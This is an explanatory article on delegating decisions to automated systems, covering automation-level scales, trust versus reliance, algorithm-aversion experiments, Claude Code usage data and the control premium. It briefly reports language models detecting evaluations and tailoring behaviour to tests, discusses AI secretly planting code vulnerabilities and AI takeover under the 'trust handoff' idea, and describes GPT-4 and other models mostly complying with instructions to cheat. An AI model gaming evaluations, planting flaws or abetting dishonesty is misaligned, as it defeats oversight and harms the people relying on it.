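# Would people give up control to a perfect AI? Trust, reliance and the delegation of decisions to automated systems

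## What does it mean to hand a decision to a machine?

Delegating a decision to an automated system means letting the system make the decision and carry it out, rather than taking its advice and then deciding for oneself. Pilots delegate to autopilots, banks to programs that approve small loans, and programmers to software agents that write and run code. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have asked since at least the 1970s how delegation affects the people involved. Economists have since measured how much people will give up to keep control of a decision, and philosophers disagree about whether people should keep making decisions that a machine would make better.

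Route navigation shows how gradually a decision can pass to a machine. A driver crossing a city looks at a map on her phone that marks heavy traffic in red, and she picks the road. If she opens a navigation app, she gets one recommended route and an arrival time, and may ignore both. The app might also switch to a faster road after ten seconds unless she taps the screen to refuse. A self-driving car steers onto the new route without asking her, and she learns of the change when the car turns. The same calculation could produce both the app's recommendation and the car's turn, but the two differ in what happens if she does nothing.

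### Levels and functions

The best-known scale of these steps comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms. The scale ranks the ways an operator and a computer could divide the work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated it in 2000, and Gawron's *Automation in Aviation* (2019) reprints their version. The table paraphrases that version, with the driver added.

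| Level | What the computer does | The driver's case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | She drives from memory |
| 2 | Offers all the options | The app lists every route |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The app shows three routes |
| 4 | Recommends one | The app shows one route |
| 5 | Carries out the recommendation if the person approves | The car changes route when she taps "yes" |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes within a set time | The car changes route unless she taps "no" |
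| 7 | Acts, then always reports | The car turns and displays the new route |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if asked | She can look up the change if she wonders |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only when its own program calls for it | The car displays only large detours |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The car has no display and no controls |

Delegation begins at level 6, where the system acts even if the person is not paying attention. At level 5 it waits for her to agree. Endsley and Kiris, in a five-step scale from 1995 that Gawron summarises, count the system as the one that decides even when the person has to concur. This is reasonable, since a person who approves everything has decided very little. Gawron adds that aircraft operators sometimes use a cruder scale: flying by hand, flying on autopilot for short periods, and flying for hours on autopilot coupled to the flight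 management computer.

A single ladder of automation levels also can't show that a system does nearly all of one part of a job and none of another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each to a different degree. An ordinary navigation app acquires almost all the information (satellite position, traffic reports) and does almost all the analysis (travel times), then recommends a route and leaves the steering to the driver. With cruise control, the driver decides on a speed and the car maintains it. The early functions affect control more than they seem to, because they determine what the later ones can work with. A driver who sees three routes on her screen can choose freely among them, but the software has already ruled out the others.

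AI products now let users choose roughly where on the scale to work. The programming tool Claude Code has one mode that only plans, one that asks before each edit and one that edits automatically. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) cites Claude Code as an example and reduces the scale to three arrangements for a bargaining experiment. The Advisor proposes and the person decides. The Delegate decides and acts while the person watches. The Coach criticises the person's own proposal before it goes ahead, much as the study modes in current chatbots do. The Coach has no place on the older scale, where any help from the computer starts with the computer's own options.

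The ladder also doesn't cover who is accountable for the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that handing over a task properly includes transferring authority, responsibility and accountability, and that the right amount of oversight depends on the task as well as the system. One of its criteria is reversibility. A program that drafts an email without asking and one that sends an email without asking might both sit at level 7, but only the draft can be discarded.

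### Trust, reliance, misuse and disuse

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), argue for distinguishing trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. She relies on a system when she follows its output or leaves the task to it. A driver may follow a navigation app every day despite thinking poorly of it, while her neighbour may think the app excellent but drive from memory because typing in the address is a nuisance.

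Lee and See use a model from social psychology to connect trust to reliance. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent the act. An operator who trusts the automation may have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Her workload and her confidence in her own ability also affect whether she uses it. Other researchers have defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the vulnerable position itself. Lee and See object that such definitions mix up the effect of trust with the effects of other influences on behaviour.

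Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed research that correlated people's trust in automation with how much they depended on it, and found that on average the correlation across people was quite low. So if most respondents to a survey say they distrust AI, that is weak evidence about how many of them use it, and heavy use is weak evidence that people trust it.

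People can rely on automation too much or too little. The usual names for these errors, misuse and disuse, come from a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is over-reliance, and disuse is the neglect or under-use of automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues noted in *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, that operators often make both errors.

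Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which can be common even when a system seems accurate to its designer. Suppose a fault occurs on one day in a thousand, and a warning system catches every fault but also goes off wrongly on one day in a hundred. The designer can truthfully say that it never misses a fault and is wrong on only 1% of ordinary days. But over a thousand days the alarm sounds about eleven times, and ten of those alarms are false, so the operator stops responding. Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, without considering how well a person can do it.

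A bad outcome does not by itself prove misuse. Someone who follows a navigation app that is right 99 times in 100 has relied on it sensibly, even if it once leads her into a traffic jam. Whether she relied on it too much depends on how good the system is at that task and how much time and effort checking would have taken. Two kinds of misuse are automation complacency, which is checking a system less than its faults warrant, and automation bias, which is using its output instead of looking for evidence oneself.

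### Three senses of "perfect"

Nearly all of these problems arise because the machine has faults or because its user misjudges them. By imagining a perfect AI, we can set the faults aside and see which reasons for keeping control remain. But "perfect" can mean accurate, aligned or verified, and each answers a different objection to giving up control.

A perfectly accurate system makes no errors, such as a wrong turning, a missed tumour or a rare failure that a tired operator would have had to catch. But accuracy doesn't determine whose purposes the system serves. A navigation app could calculate every travel time correctly and still send the driver the long way round because its owner takes a fee from a petrol station on that road.

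An aligned system shares the person's aims. Economists have long studied misalignment between people as the principal-agent problem, in which someone delegates a task to an agent with different motives, who withholds information or pursues his own ends. Tomašev and colleagues apply this problem to AI, where it can arise without a hidden motive. The designers may have specified the objective badly, or the system may have found a loophole that earns a high score but defeats the purpose. An aligned system can still make mistakes. An app whose only objective is to get a driver home quickly will fail her if its map is out of date. On some tasks, alignment and accuracy are hard to separate. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a request for a compelling logo, where there is little for a system to be accurate about except what the client wants.

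A system might be accurate and aligned while the people using it had no way to establish either. They could not tell it apart from a system with a flaw that had not yet appeared, so refusing it could be reasonable. Verification answers that objection, but it is harder to achieve than accuracy or alignment. The aviation researcher Charles Billings warned in 1997, in a passage that Gawron quotes, that the more complex software becomes, the harder it is to verify that it will work as desired in all the conditions an aircraft may meet. Language models add a difficulty that autopilots never posed. Tomašev and colleagues point to experiments, in controlled settings, in which models detected that they were being evaluated or tailored their behaviour to the test. Passing every test is therefore weaker evidence of reliability for a language model than for an engine.

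People can sometimes check a system's result instead of checking the system. A mathematical proof, for example, can come from any source if someone can check it line by line. Open-ended research can't be checked this way, so the person who delegates it needs either laborious oversight or good reason to trust the system itself.

Suppose a system is accurate, aligned and verified. On Lee and See's definition, it would hardly call for trust, because trust applies in situations of uncertainty, leaving only reliance to discuss. A driver could still refuse to let it choose the route for reasons other than errors, hidden purposes or her own ignorance of them. She might like choosing her road, or believe that somebody has to answer for the choice. If she has four passengers who disagree, she could object that "her aims" poorly describes what they want. She might also point out that a system that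 makes no errors can still lose power, so it matters whether she remembers the way.

### Handing off trust and handing off decisions

In March 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, a detailed story of how superhuman AI might arrive, proposed a further distinction for advanced AI, between a trust handoff and a decision handoff. A trust handoff puts AI systems in a position where they could seriously harm people if they chose to. A decision handoff lets AI systems decide in practice, even if a person formally approves. The August 2026 post *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* takes up this distinction.

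His small examples come from programming. In the example of a trust handoff, a programmer has Claude Code write most of a codebase. The model developer's own security evaluations indicate that the model could have planted vulnerabilities without the programmer noticing, and the programmer reckons that it probably did not. In the example of a decision handoff, the programmer stops choosing file structures or how the interface should work behind the scenes, states a goal, and presses tab to accept whatever comes back unless a two-second glance shows it to be absurd. This programmer is still at level 5 on the ten-level scale, approving every step, which suggests that the formal level may reveal little about who is deciding.

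People can hand off trust and decisions separately. A programmer who makes every design decision but could not spot a planted flaw has handed off only trust. A driver who follows every direction from her navigation app has handed off only decisions, and the worst likely result is that she arrives late. Kokotajlo is mainly concerned with much larger cases, in which AI systems could plausibly take over the world if they tried, or in which they steer the course of society. He compares the choice to a charity's board hiring a chief executive. A candidate might be honest, obey every instruction and leave quietly when dismissed, but still be wrong for the job because she has different values or is more willing to take risks. Likewise, an AI can be trustworthy in this sense without being aligned, which is a stricter requirement.

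Kokotajlo's distinction also makes it harder for someone whose plan gives AI systems enormous power to deny that it hands anything over. They may reply that a human stays "in the loop" and signs the decisions, but a signature does not limit what the systems could do. Kokotajlo expects those who run AI programmes to hand off trust too early and decisions too late.

Readers of the proposal objected that the line is hard to draw. A company's employees could wreck it if they all chose to, and the board spends little time watching them, yet nobody says the shareholders have handed off trust to the staff. One commenter asked whether an elaborate scheme in which AI systems monitor one another would avoid a trust handoff or be one. Without a threshold, nobody could show that a forecast of "trust handoff by 2028" had failed. A speaker could also defend the claim that handoff is inevitable by pointing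 to mild cases, then talk as if the reckless ones were inevitable too. The commenter preferred to ask how much oversight there is, how well designed the checks are, and whether one AI holds power or several competing ones do. The proposers, who were still deciding whether to keep the terms, conceded that the comparison with employees left them dissatisfied, but denied that the concepts were unfalsifiable.

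The objection is a reason not to treat handoff as an event with a date. It is a weaker objection to comparing one arrangement with another, and Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* already treats handoff as a matter of degree. In that account, how badly off people would be if the AI turned out to be seriously misaligned and how much of the work they leave to it can each vary continuously, and from task to task. The word "trust" raises a separate problem, because Kokotajlo uses it for the position of being exposed to the AI, a usage Lee and See warned against. In his sense, a government could complete a trust handoff while trusting its systems very little, because it feared a rival more.

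A handoff also need not be final. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AI systems might later return decisions to people, and argues that this is likely enough that people should maintain their own decision-making institutions in the meantime.

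## Do people let a machine decide when it is better than they are?

Simple statistical formulas often forecast better than people do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), trace the evidence to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies of topics such as academic performance and parole violations and found that formulas outperformed human judges. In 2000, Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas outperformed people by about 10% on average. Yet people often choose the human forecaster, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. Researchers have also found the opposite, algorithm appreciation, in experiments that look quite similar.

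### Betting on a model that makes mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that people turn against algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. In their first experiment, 361 people in a university laboratory played business school admissions officers. They read real past students' application data, such as test scores, essay quality and work experience, and predicted each student's later success as a percentile among classmates. They also learned that the admissions office had a statistical model that analysts had built from the same kind of data on hundreds of students.

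The researchers varied what people saw before making a choice. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answer after each. Another group watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned the right answers. A third group forecast alongside the model and saw both sets of errors, while a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. They earned $1 for each chosen forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The choice covered all ten students, so people who picked the model delegated every forecast to it and could not overrule it on a case that looked wrong.

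Most people who knew nothing of the model's record bet on it, but those who had seen it make forecasts were much less likely to, and most of them chose the human instead. Seeing their own errors did not put people off their own forecasts in the same way. The model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with the $1.38 they earned from their own.

Across all five experiments, the people who saw both forecasters perform were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 610 of these 741 people saw it do better. When Dietvorst and colleagues looked only at people who saw the model do better, the drop in its popularity remained statistically significant in three of the four experiments where they could test it.

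In two of the experiments, the model outperformed people by a much larger margin. People recruited online ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers and missed by eight or nine places on average, about twice the model's error. Seeing the model perform still made them less likely to choose it. The effect also appeared in another experiment, where the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation. Pride may still play a part, since people seemed more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves.

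In the first experiment, most people who had seen how both they and the model performed bet on themselves, even though on average they thought the model was slightly better. They guessed that the model would come within five percentiles of the correct answer 37% of the time and that they would do so 32% of the time. People in the control group guessed 47% for the model and 37% for themselves. The true rates were about 18% and 14%. Seeing the model perform therefore gave people a more accurate opinion of it but led them to a worse choice.

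It is reasonable to lose some confidence in a model after seeing it make mistakes. People who watched only the model had not tried the task and could not know how badly they would do, but people who had seen both the model's results and their own did not have that excuse for abandoning it. Confidence in the model fell from about 3.1 to 2.6 on a five-point scale among those who had watched it, while people's confidence in themselves stayed near 2.6 whether or not they had seen their own mistakes. Most people who had equal confidence in the two bet on the human.

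Dietvorst and colleagues did not test a machine that was many times more accurate than a person. They supposed that a large enough advantage would win people over, as when people see an algorithm predict every outcome exactly. A perfectly accurate AI would never make the mistakes that set off this kind of aversion. However, some people in these experiments refused the model before seeing it make any mistake, and the researchers could not say why.

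### A small power to adjust

Most real forecasting problems are too noisy for any model to avoid visible errors. If people abandon algorithms that make errors, they will reject nearly every one they get to evaluate. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tried to solve this problem by letting people correct the model.

In one experiment, 288 people had to predict the percentile scores of 20 real high-school students on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Everyone read that a statistical model was available and that its estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The bonus was $5 for an average error of up to five percentiles and fell by $1 for every further five. The first group had to choose between using only the model's forecasts and only their own. The second group had the same choice, but anyone who picked the model could adjust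 each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In the third group, those who picked the model could replace 10 of its 20 forecasts with any number they liked. The fourth group saw the model's forecasts and could use them as much or as little as they wished.

People were considerably more likely to choose the model if they could change its forecasts, and they forecast more accurately as a result. Earlier research had found that human adjustments often make an algorithm's forecasts worse. Here the adjustments could do only limited damage, and many people would otherwise have ignored the model.

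In a second experiment the researchers varied how much people could adjust the model's forecasts, and this made little difference to how many chose the model. Someone who wanted only to correct errors should value large adjustments more than small ones, because a small adjustment can't fix a large error. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the outcome but cared little about how much. In a third experiment, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process, thought better of the model, and were more likely to choose an algorithm for later forecasts. Tight limits on adjustment satisfied them about as well as complete freedom did, and led to better performance in the long run.

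People's desire to adjust forecasts may have little to do with machines. In a supplementary experiment, people were also more willing to use a previous participant's forecasts when they could modify them. The researchers suggest that people want to be able to intervene in any process that they expect to go wrong. If so, they would have no reason to adjust a perfect AI unless they also valued control for its own sake, which economists measure as a control premium.

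### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, object that people who choose their own judgement over an algorithm's may be overconfident rather than particularly distrustful of machines. People tend to discount anyone's advice in favour of their own opinion. To separate these explanations, Logg and colleagues gave people identical advice and changed only its label.

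In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, the average guess of 415 people in an earlier study and one pound short of the truth. Some participants read that it was the average of other people's estimates. Others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates, which was also true, since averaging is a simple algorithm. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

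weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it completely. The average weight was 0.45 when the advice was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to people. At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would revise her guess to 152 if told the advice came from an algorithm and to 149 if told it came from people.

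The same preference appeared when people forecast the popularity of songs and even when they predicted how attractive one stranger would find another. When Logg and colleagues asked researchers in the field to predict the result of the attraction experiment, the researchers predicted the opposite.

People can show algorithm appreciation in this sense and still use an algorithm too little. A person who gets advice from one randomly chosen stranger should generally give it a weight of about 0.5, since the stranger is as likely to be right as she is. She should give the average of 415 guesses much more weight, yet people gave it a weight below 0.5 even when they thought a computer had produced it.

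The preference also weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, instead of between an algorithm's and another person's. Professionals who regularly make forecasts relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. The people most likely to have a decision to delegate are often professionals choosing between an algorithm's judgment and their own.

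Logg and colleagues' results conflict less with the 2015 experiments than the names "aversion" and "appreciation" suggest. Their participants had not seen the algorithm fail before receiving its advice, and neither had the 2015 control groups, who also preferred the algorithm. Logg and colleagues complain that later authors cite the 2015 paper as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, which it never claimed. Even seeing an algorithm make mistakes doesn't always produce aversion. They cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people still agreed more with a computer "expert system" than with a human after seeing the system err.

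### Capability and personal treatment

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Lu, Qin and colleagues, combined 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI when it seems more capable than a human at the task and the task does not seem to call for treating them as individuals, and that they otherwise prefer a human. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) illustrates this with stock forecasts and skin cancer. People readily turn to AI for the forecasts, but patients may want a human doctor to read an image even if the AI is more accurate, because they feel that a medical decision should take account of their own circumstances.

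The pooled results fit this pattern, with people preferring AI by d = 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37) where it seemed more capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary, and preferring humans by d = 0.50 (0.37 to 0.63) in the remaining contexts. Here d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people vary. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.27 means that a randomly chosen person rating the AI gives a higher mark than a randomly chosen person rating the human about 58% of the time. With a d of 0.50 in favour of humans, the human gets the higher mark about 64% of the time. Both preferences are moderate, and many people have the opposite one. *In Praise of Computation* similarly reports that people split about evenly when choosing between a human and an algorithm across various settings, and that many don't change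 their minds when they learn more about the algorithm.

Several other factors affected the size of the preference in the meta-analysis. People were more favourable to physical robots than to algorithms. They were also more favourable when studies measured attitudes rather than behaviour, and when each participant saw only the AI or only the human instead of comparing them. Appreciation was stronger in countries with low unemployment, and aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use. These last two findings compare countries, so they don't show that more educated people within a country are warier of AI.

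Lu, Qin and colleagues' account only partly explains the 2015 airline experiment. In the larger of the two airline studies, Dietvorst and colleagues looked at people who expected the model to make more perfect predictions than they would. Among those who had not watched the model make predictions, 63% bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. The account correctly implies that most of these people would choose the model, because ranking states by passenger numbers requires no personal treatment. It does not explain why watching the model made some of them less willing to bet on it when they still thought it was the better forecaster.

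The account does better at explaining which remedies work. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 32 experiments that tried to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was small, at 0.23 on a similar scale, but changing the setting in which people encountered the algorithm had an effect of 0.55. One promising method they identify is describing the task in more objective terms, which would presumably make personal treatment seem less necessary. Another is telling people how many others found the algorithm useful. That could increase the use of a bad algorithm just as easily, so a successful remedy for aversion might leave people relying on a system more than they should.

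### Judging advice and acting on it

The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises another meta-analysis, which distinguishes people who must decide whether to follow advice from people who only evaluate it. Those who had to decide generally preferred human advice, while those who only evaluated it showed no significant preference. For example, people were more likely to adopt a health plan from a human, but rated an AI's plan just as highly when they did not have to follow it. The preference for humans also weakened when the decision felt remote or had little personal relevance.

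This partly supports Lu, Qin and colleagues' account based on capability and personal treatment. They also found people warier of AI in their behaviour than in their attitudes. But their account has trouble explaining the health plan results. The bystander and the patient are considering the same AI and the same kind of task, so they should react alike if the task alone determines how capable the AI seems and how much personal treatment matters. Lu, Qin and colleagues could answer that only the patient needs the plan to fit her. That seems right, but it means a person's preference depends on whose life the decision affects as well as on the type of decision.

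It also limits what surveys can show about delegation. A respondent who agrees that an AI would choose better treatments than a doctor is judging as a bystander. She may feel differently about her own treatment, and her view may change again if the AI would start it without asking her.

### What people let AI agents do

In all these experiments, people made a few choices about an unfamiliar system, for small stakes or none. Users of AI agents make such choices all day, often for months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how users make them in Claude Code, the company's own agent. By default, users must approve each action, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Those who switch to automatic approval move to about level 7.

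People with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved everything the tool did in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the tool more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages). Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the tool run and step in when something goes wrong.

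This is plausible, but there are other explanations, some of which Anthropic raises. Experienced users may take on harder projects that need more correction. Some of the growth in automatic approval may come from people discovering a setting they would have liked from the start. Users who disliked the tool's mistakes may also have quit long before session 750, so the figures for later sessions would leave them out. And users who have turned off the approval prompts can no longer object by refusing one, so they may interrupt the tool instead.

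Many interruptions aren't objections. In Anthropic's sample, users made 32% of interruptions to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% because the tool was slow, had hung or was doing too much. They made another 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of approval prompts and that people stop paying close attention after enough of them. Users who switch to automatic approval may therefore give up less control than the higher level of automation suggests. But the 93% figure doesn't measure inattention, because a careful user would also approve most proposals from a tool that is usually right.

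Later data from the same company show which decisions people hand over. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. A single figure for "autonomy" would hide this difference, as a single scale of automation levels does.

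In the same data, a typical prompt from an expert in the task set off about 12 actions, and one from a novice about five. The experienced forecasters studied by Logg and colleagues relied on algorithms less than lay people did, but they were weighing a rival estimate against their own, while an expert programmer is giving instructions to a tool and can tell whether it has carried them out. The gap between experts and novices may also come partly from how expertise was measured. A language model rated each user's expertise from the transcript, partly by how precise the user's directions were, and precise directions probably make longer stretches of work possible.

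These logs record reliance but don't measure trust. One programmer may turn on automatic approval because months of use have convinced her that the tool rarely makes mistakes, and another because she is working on a disposable copy of the code, where mistakes do no harm. The logs don't show whether a user who corrects nothing is checking every step or not watching at all. Software is also unusual in that people can often test it and undo changes before anyone depends on them. Anthropic warns that trust may develop more slowly in law, medicine or finance, where checking an answer can take a lot of work.

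### Delegating in order to cheat

People may delegate a job to a machine because they think it will do the job well, or because it will do something they would be ashamed to do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested the second reason in a series of experiments, published in *Nature* as *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025).

Participants took a standard test of honesty. They saw the results of ten die rolls and reported them, earning one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2 and so on up to six. An honest person would earn about 35 cents, and someone who always reported a six would earn 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them and instructed it by writing a rule for each number, choosing a set of example reports for it to learn from, or turning a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize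 profit".

In one experiment, with 597 people, those in the machine groups had to delegate. In a second, with 801 people, those in the machine groups could instead report for themselves, and the honesty figures for these groups cover only those who delegated. The table gives the approximate share who were honest in each experiment, with 95% confidence intervals.

| How the rolls were reported | Honest | Delegation compulsory | Delegation optional |
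|---|---|---|---|
| By the participant | 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| By machine, following explicit rules | 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| By machine, learning from chosen examples | 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| By machine, following a goal on the dial | 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that only 12–16% of people were honest when they instructed the machine with a dial. Köbis and colleagues think the dial gave people deniability. They could turn it towards profit and leave the machine to work out how to get it, whereas writing "if the die shows 1, report 6" is plainly a lie. A supplementary experiment with different labels on the dial produced similar results, so the wording was not responsible. Even when people had to write explicit rules, they were less honest than when they acted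 on their own, which the researchers had not expected.

About half of the participants delegated whichever method was on offer, although the researchers had also expected more people to delegate when the instructions could be vague. This counts against the idea that people sought out the machine as cover for cheating they had already planned. It seems more likely that the dial changed what they asked for once they were delegating. A supplementary study gives better evidence of a dishonest motive. When participants could pick an agent based on its past reports, they preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

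Written instructions to a language model produced less cheating than the dial. About a quarter of these instructions were dishonest, roughly the rate for explicit rules, and in the die-roll task people were no more dishonest when writing to a machine than when writing to a human assistant. But when the instruction was to cheat fully, GPT-4 complied 93% of the time and human assistants 42%, although the humans lost money by refusing. In a second task, where cheating meant under-reporting income to avoid a tax that went to the Red Cross, the figures were 61% and 26%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 also mostly complied. An explicit ban on misreporting in that particular task, added to the end of the user's instruction, reduced compliance most. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may behave differently.

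Aligning the machine with its user would not prevent this kind of cheating. If anything, it would make the machine more useful to someone who wants to cheat. A human assistant who refuses to cheat is less aligned with the person giving the orders, and here those refusals made the results more honest.

In each of the two written-instruction studies, participants did the task themselves and also delegated it to both people and machines. Afterwards, 74% in each study said they would rather do it themselves in future, and so did most of those who had cheated. Doubts about the machine's competence probably don't explain this, because recording a die roll is very easy for a computer.

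## Would people keep control even if the machine were perfect?

No experiment has offered people an AI that was accurate, aligned and verified, because nobody has one. Researchers have instead tested parts of the question. Some have varied how likely a forecast is to be exactly right. One team offered people advisers with a stated accuracy of up to 100%, and another let people delegate to someone who would gain from the same choices they would. Participants in both of these studies thought they were dealing with other people. The experiments suggest that many people would hand over a decision to get a near-perfect answer, but that many would also give up money to decide for themselves, even when they don't expect to decide any better.

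### The attraction of being exactly right

People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) argues that people choose the forecasting method that seems most likely to give a near-perfect answer, rather than judging mainly by average error. They do this because they have diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that each further unit of error bothers them less than the one before. In an example from Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that misses by 2 seems larger than the difference between missing by 10 and missing by 12.

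Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People’s Preferences for Predictions*, uses a simple formula for such preferences:

penalty = error^α, with α between 0 and 1

The penalty is how bad an error seems to the person judging it. If α were 1, every unit of error would count equally. As α approaches 0, she cares only about whether the forecast was exactly right.

Suppose α is ½, so the penalty is the square root of the error. An algorithm misses by 4 every time. A human forecaster is exactly right half the time and misses by 10 the other half, for an average error of 5. The algorithm is more accurate on average, but its penalty is 2, while the human's averages about 1.6, so a person who wants the lowest average penalty picks the human. She would switch to the algorithm only if its error fell below 2.5, half the human's average.

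The formula also predicts that the same reduction in error lowers the penalty more as a machine approaches perfection. Cutting the error from 10 to 9 lowers the penalty by only 0.16, but cutting it from 1 to 0 lowers the penalty by 1. A small improvement in an excellent machine might therefore win over many more people than a large improvement in a mediocre one. A machine with no error would carry no penalty and no rival could do better, so people who cared only about forecasting error would have no reason to refuse it.

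The evidence for this account comes from nine studies with 4,820 participants. In one experiment that Chicago Booth describes, people would pay more to upgrade to a forecasting model with a better chance of being perfect than to others with the same average performance and expected earnings. All the options were models, so a wish to make the forecasts themselves can't explain that result. In other experiments, people chose between their own predictions and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. The more unpredictable the task, the more often they chose their own, even when they recognised that the algorithm did better on average.

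Dietvorst's later work shows that people strongly prefer being exactly right to being close. He told 250 people about a garden where 35 flowers had bloomed, each with up to five spotted petals. The most common number of spotted petals was five, the median was four and the average was 3.2. When asked to predict the number on the next flower, 68% answered within half a petal of five, although four would have been closer on average. He didn't pay people for accuracy, so their answers reflect their own idea of a good prediction. Confusion probably doesn't explain this, because in two similar studies people who scored higher on a short numeracy test were more likely to answer this way.

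In another study, which Chicago Booth summarises, people stuck with human forecasts after learning that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal, even though they believed it would outperform the human forecasts. Dietvorst interprets this to mean that people treat human judgement as the default and ask whether the algorithm is good enough, when they should ask whether it is better than human judgement.

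The 2015 paper on algorithm aversion cites a real case of people embracing an algorithm that performed perfectly, Nate Silver's model of the 2012 US presidential election. But people who read an election forecast give up very little control, since they were never going to decide the result themselves.

Even a perfect decision can have a bad outcome. No forecaster can know next quarter's demand for a product before the quarter ends, and the best possible treatment will fail some patients. An AI that made the best use of all available information would therefore sometimes look wrong. Dietvorst and Bharti conclude that people may refuse even the best possible algorithm in medicine and investing. They don't expect better technology to solve the problem, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future*. People would be most drawn to a perfectly accurate AI for tasks where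 a perfect answer exists and they can recognise it, such as a calculation or a route. Where luck matters, they may prefer a human who, in Dietvorst's words, "could knock it out of the park".

Dietvorst suggests, without having tested the idea, that people might be more forgiving of machine-learning systems because a system that improves with experience seems more capable of perfection than a fixed formula with the same record.

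### The price of deciding for oneself

People may also value making a decision for its own sake. Economists measure this as a control premium, the expected payoff a person gives up to make the decision themselves.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, let people bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. They also asked each person to estimate their own and their partner's chances of answering correctly. Based on those estimates, people would have maximized their expected earnings by betting on themselves in 56.4% of the decisions, but they did so in 64.9%. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to keep control.

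Owens and colleagues point out that researchers who infer beliefs from choices may therefore exaggerate people's overconfidence. The same caution applies to experiments in which people bet on their own forecasts over an algorithm's. Some of them may overrate their own judgement, but others may know that the algorithm is better and still prefer to make the forecast themselves.

Other motives can affect a quiz bet, such as pride in knowing the answer or a dislike of depending on a stranger's knowledge. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) designed a two-part method to separate the value of deciding from everything else the decision might bring.

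In the first part, a "principal" starts with the right to run a project and may pass that right to an "agent". Whoever runs the project picks one of two versions, then chooses and pays for a level of effort. That level equals the percentage chance that the project succeeds. The principal states the lowest effort from the agent at which she would hand over control. If the effort the agent has privately chosen is at least that high, he runs the project. Otherwise, she does. Her best strategy is to state the level at which she would be equally happy to keep control or hand it over.

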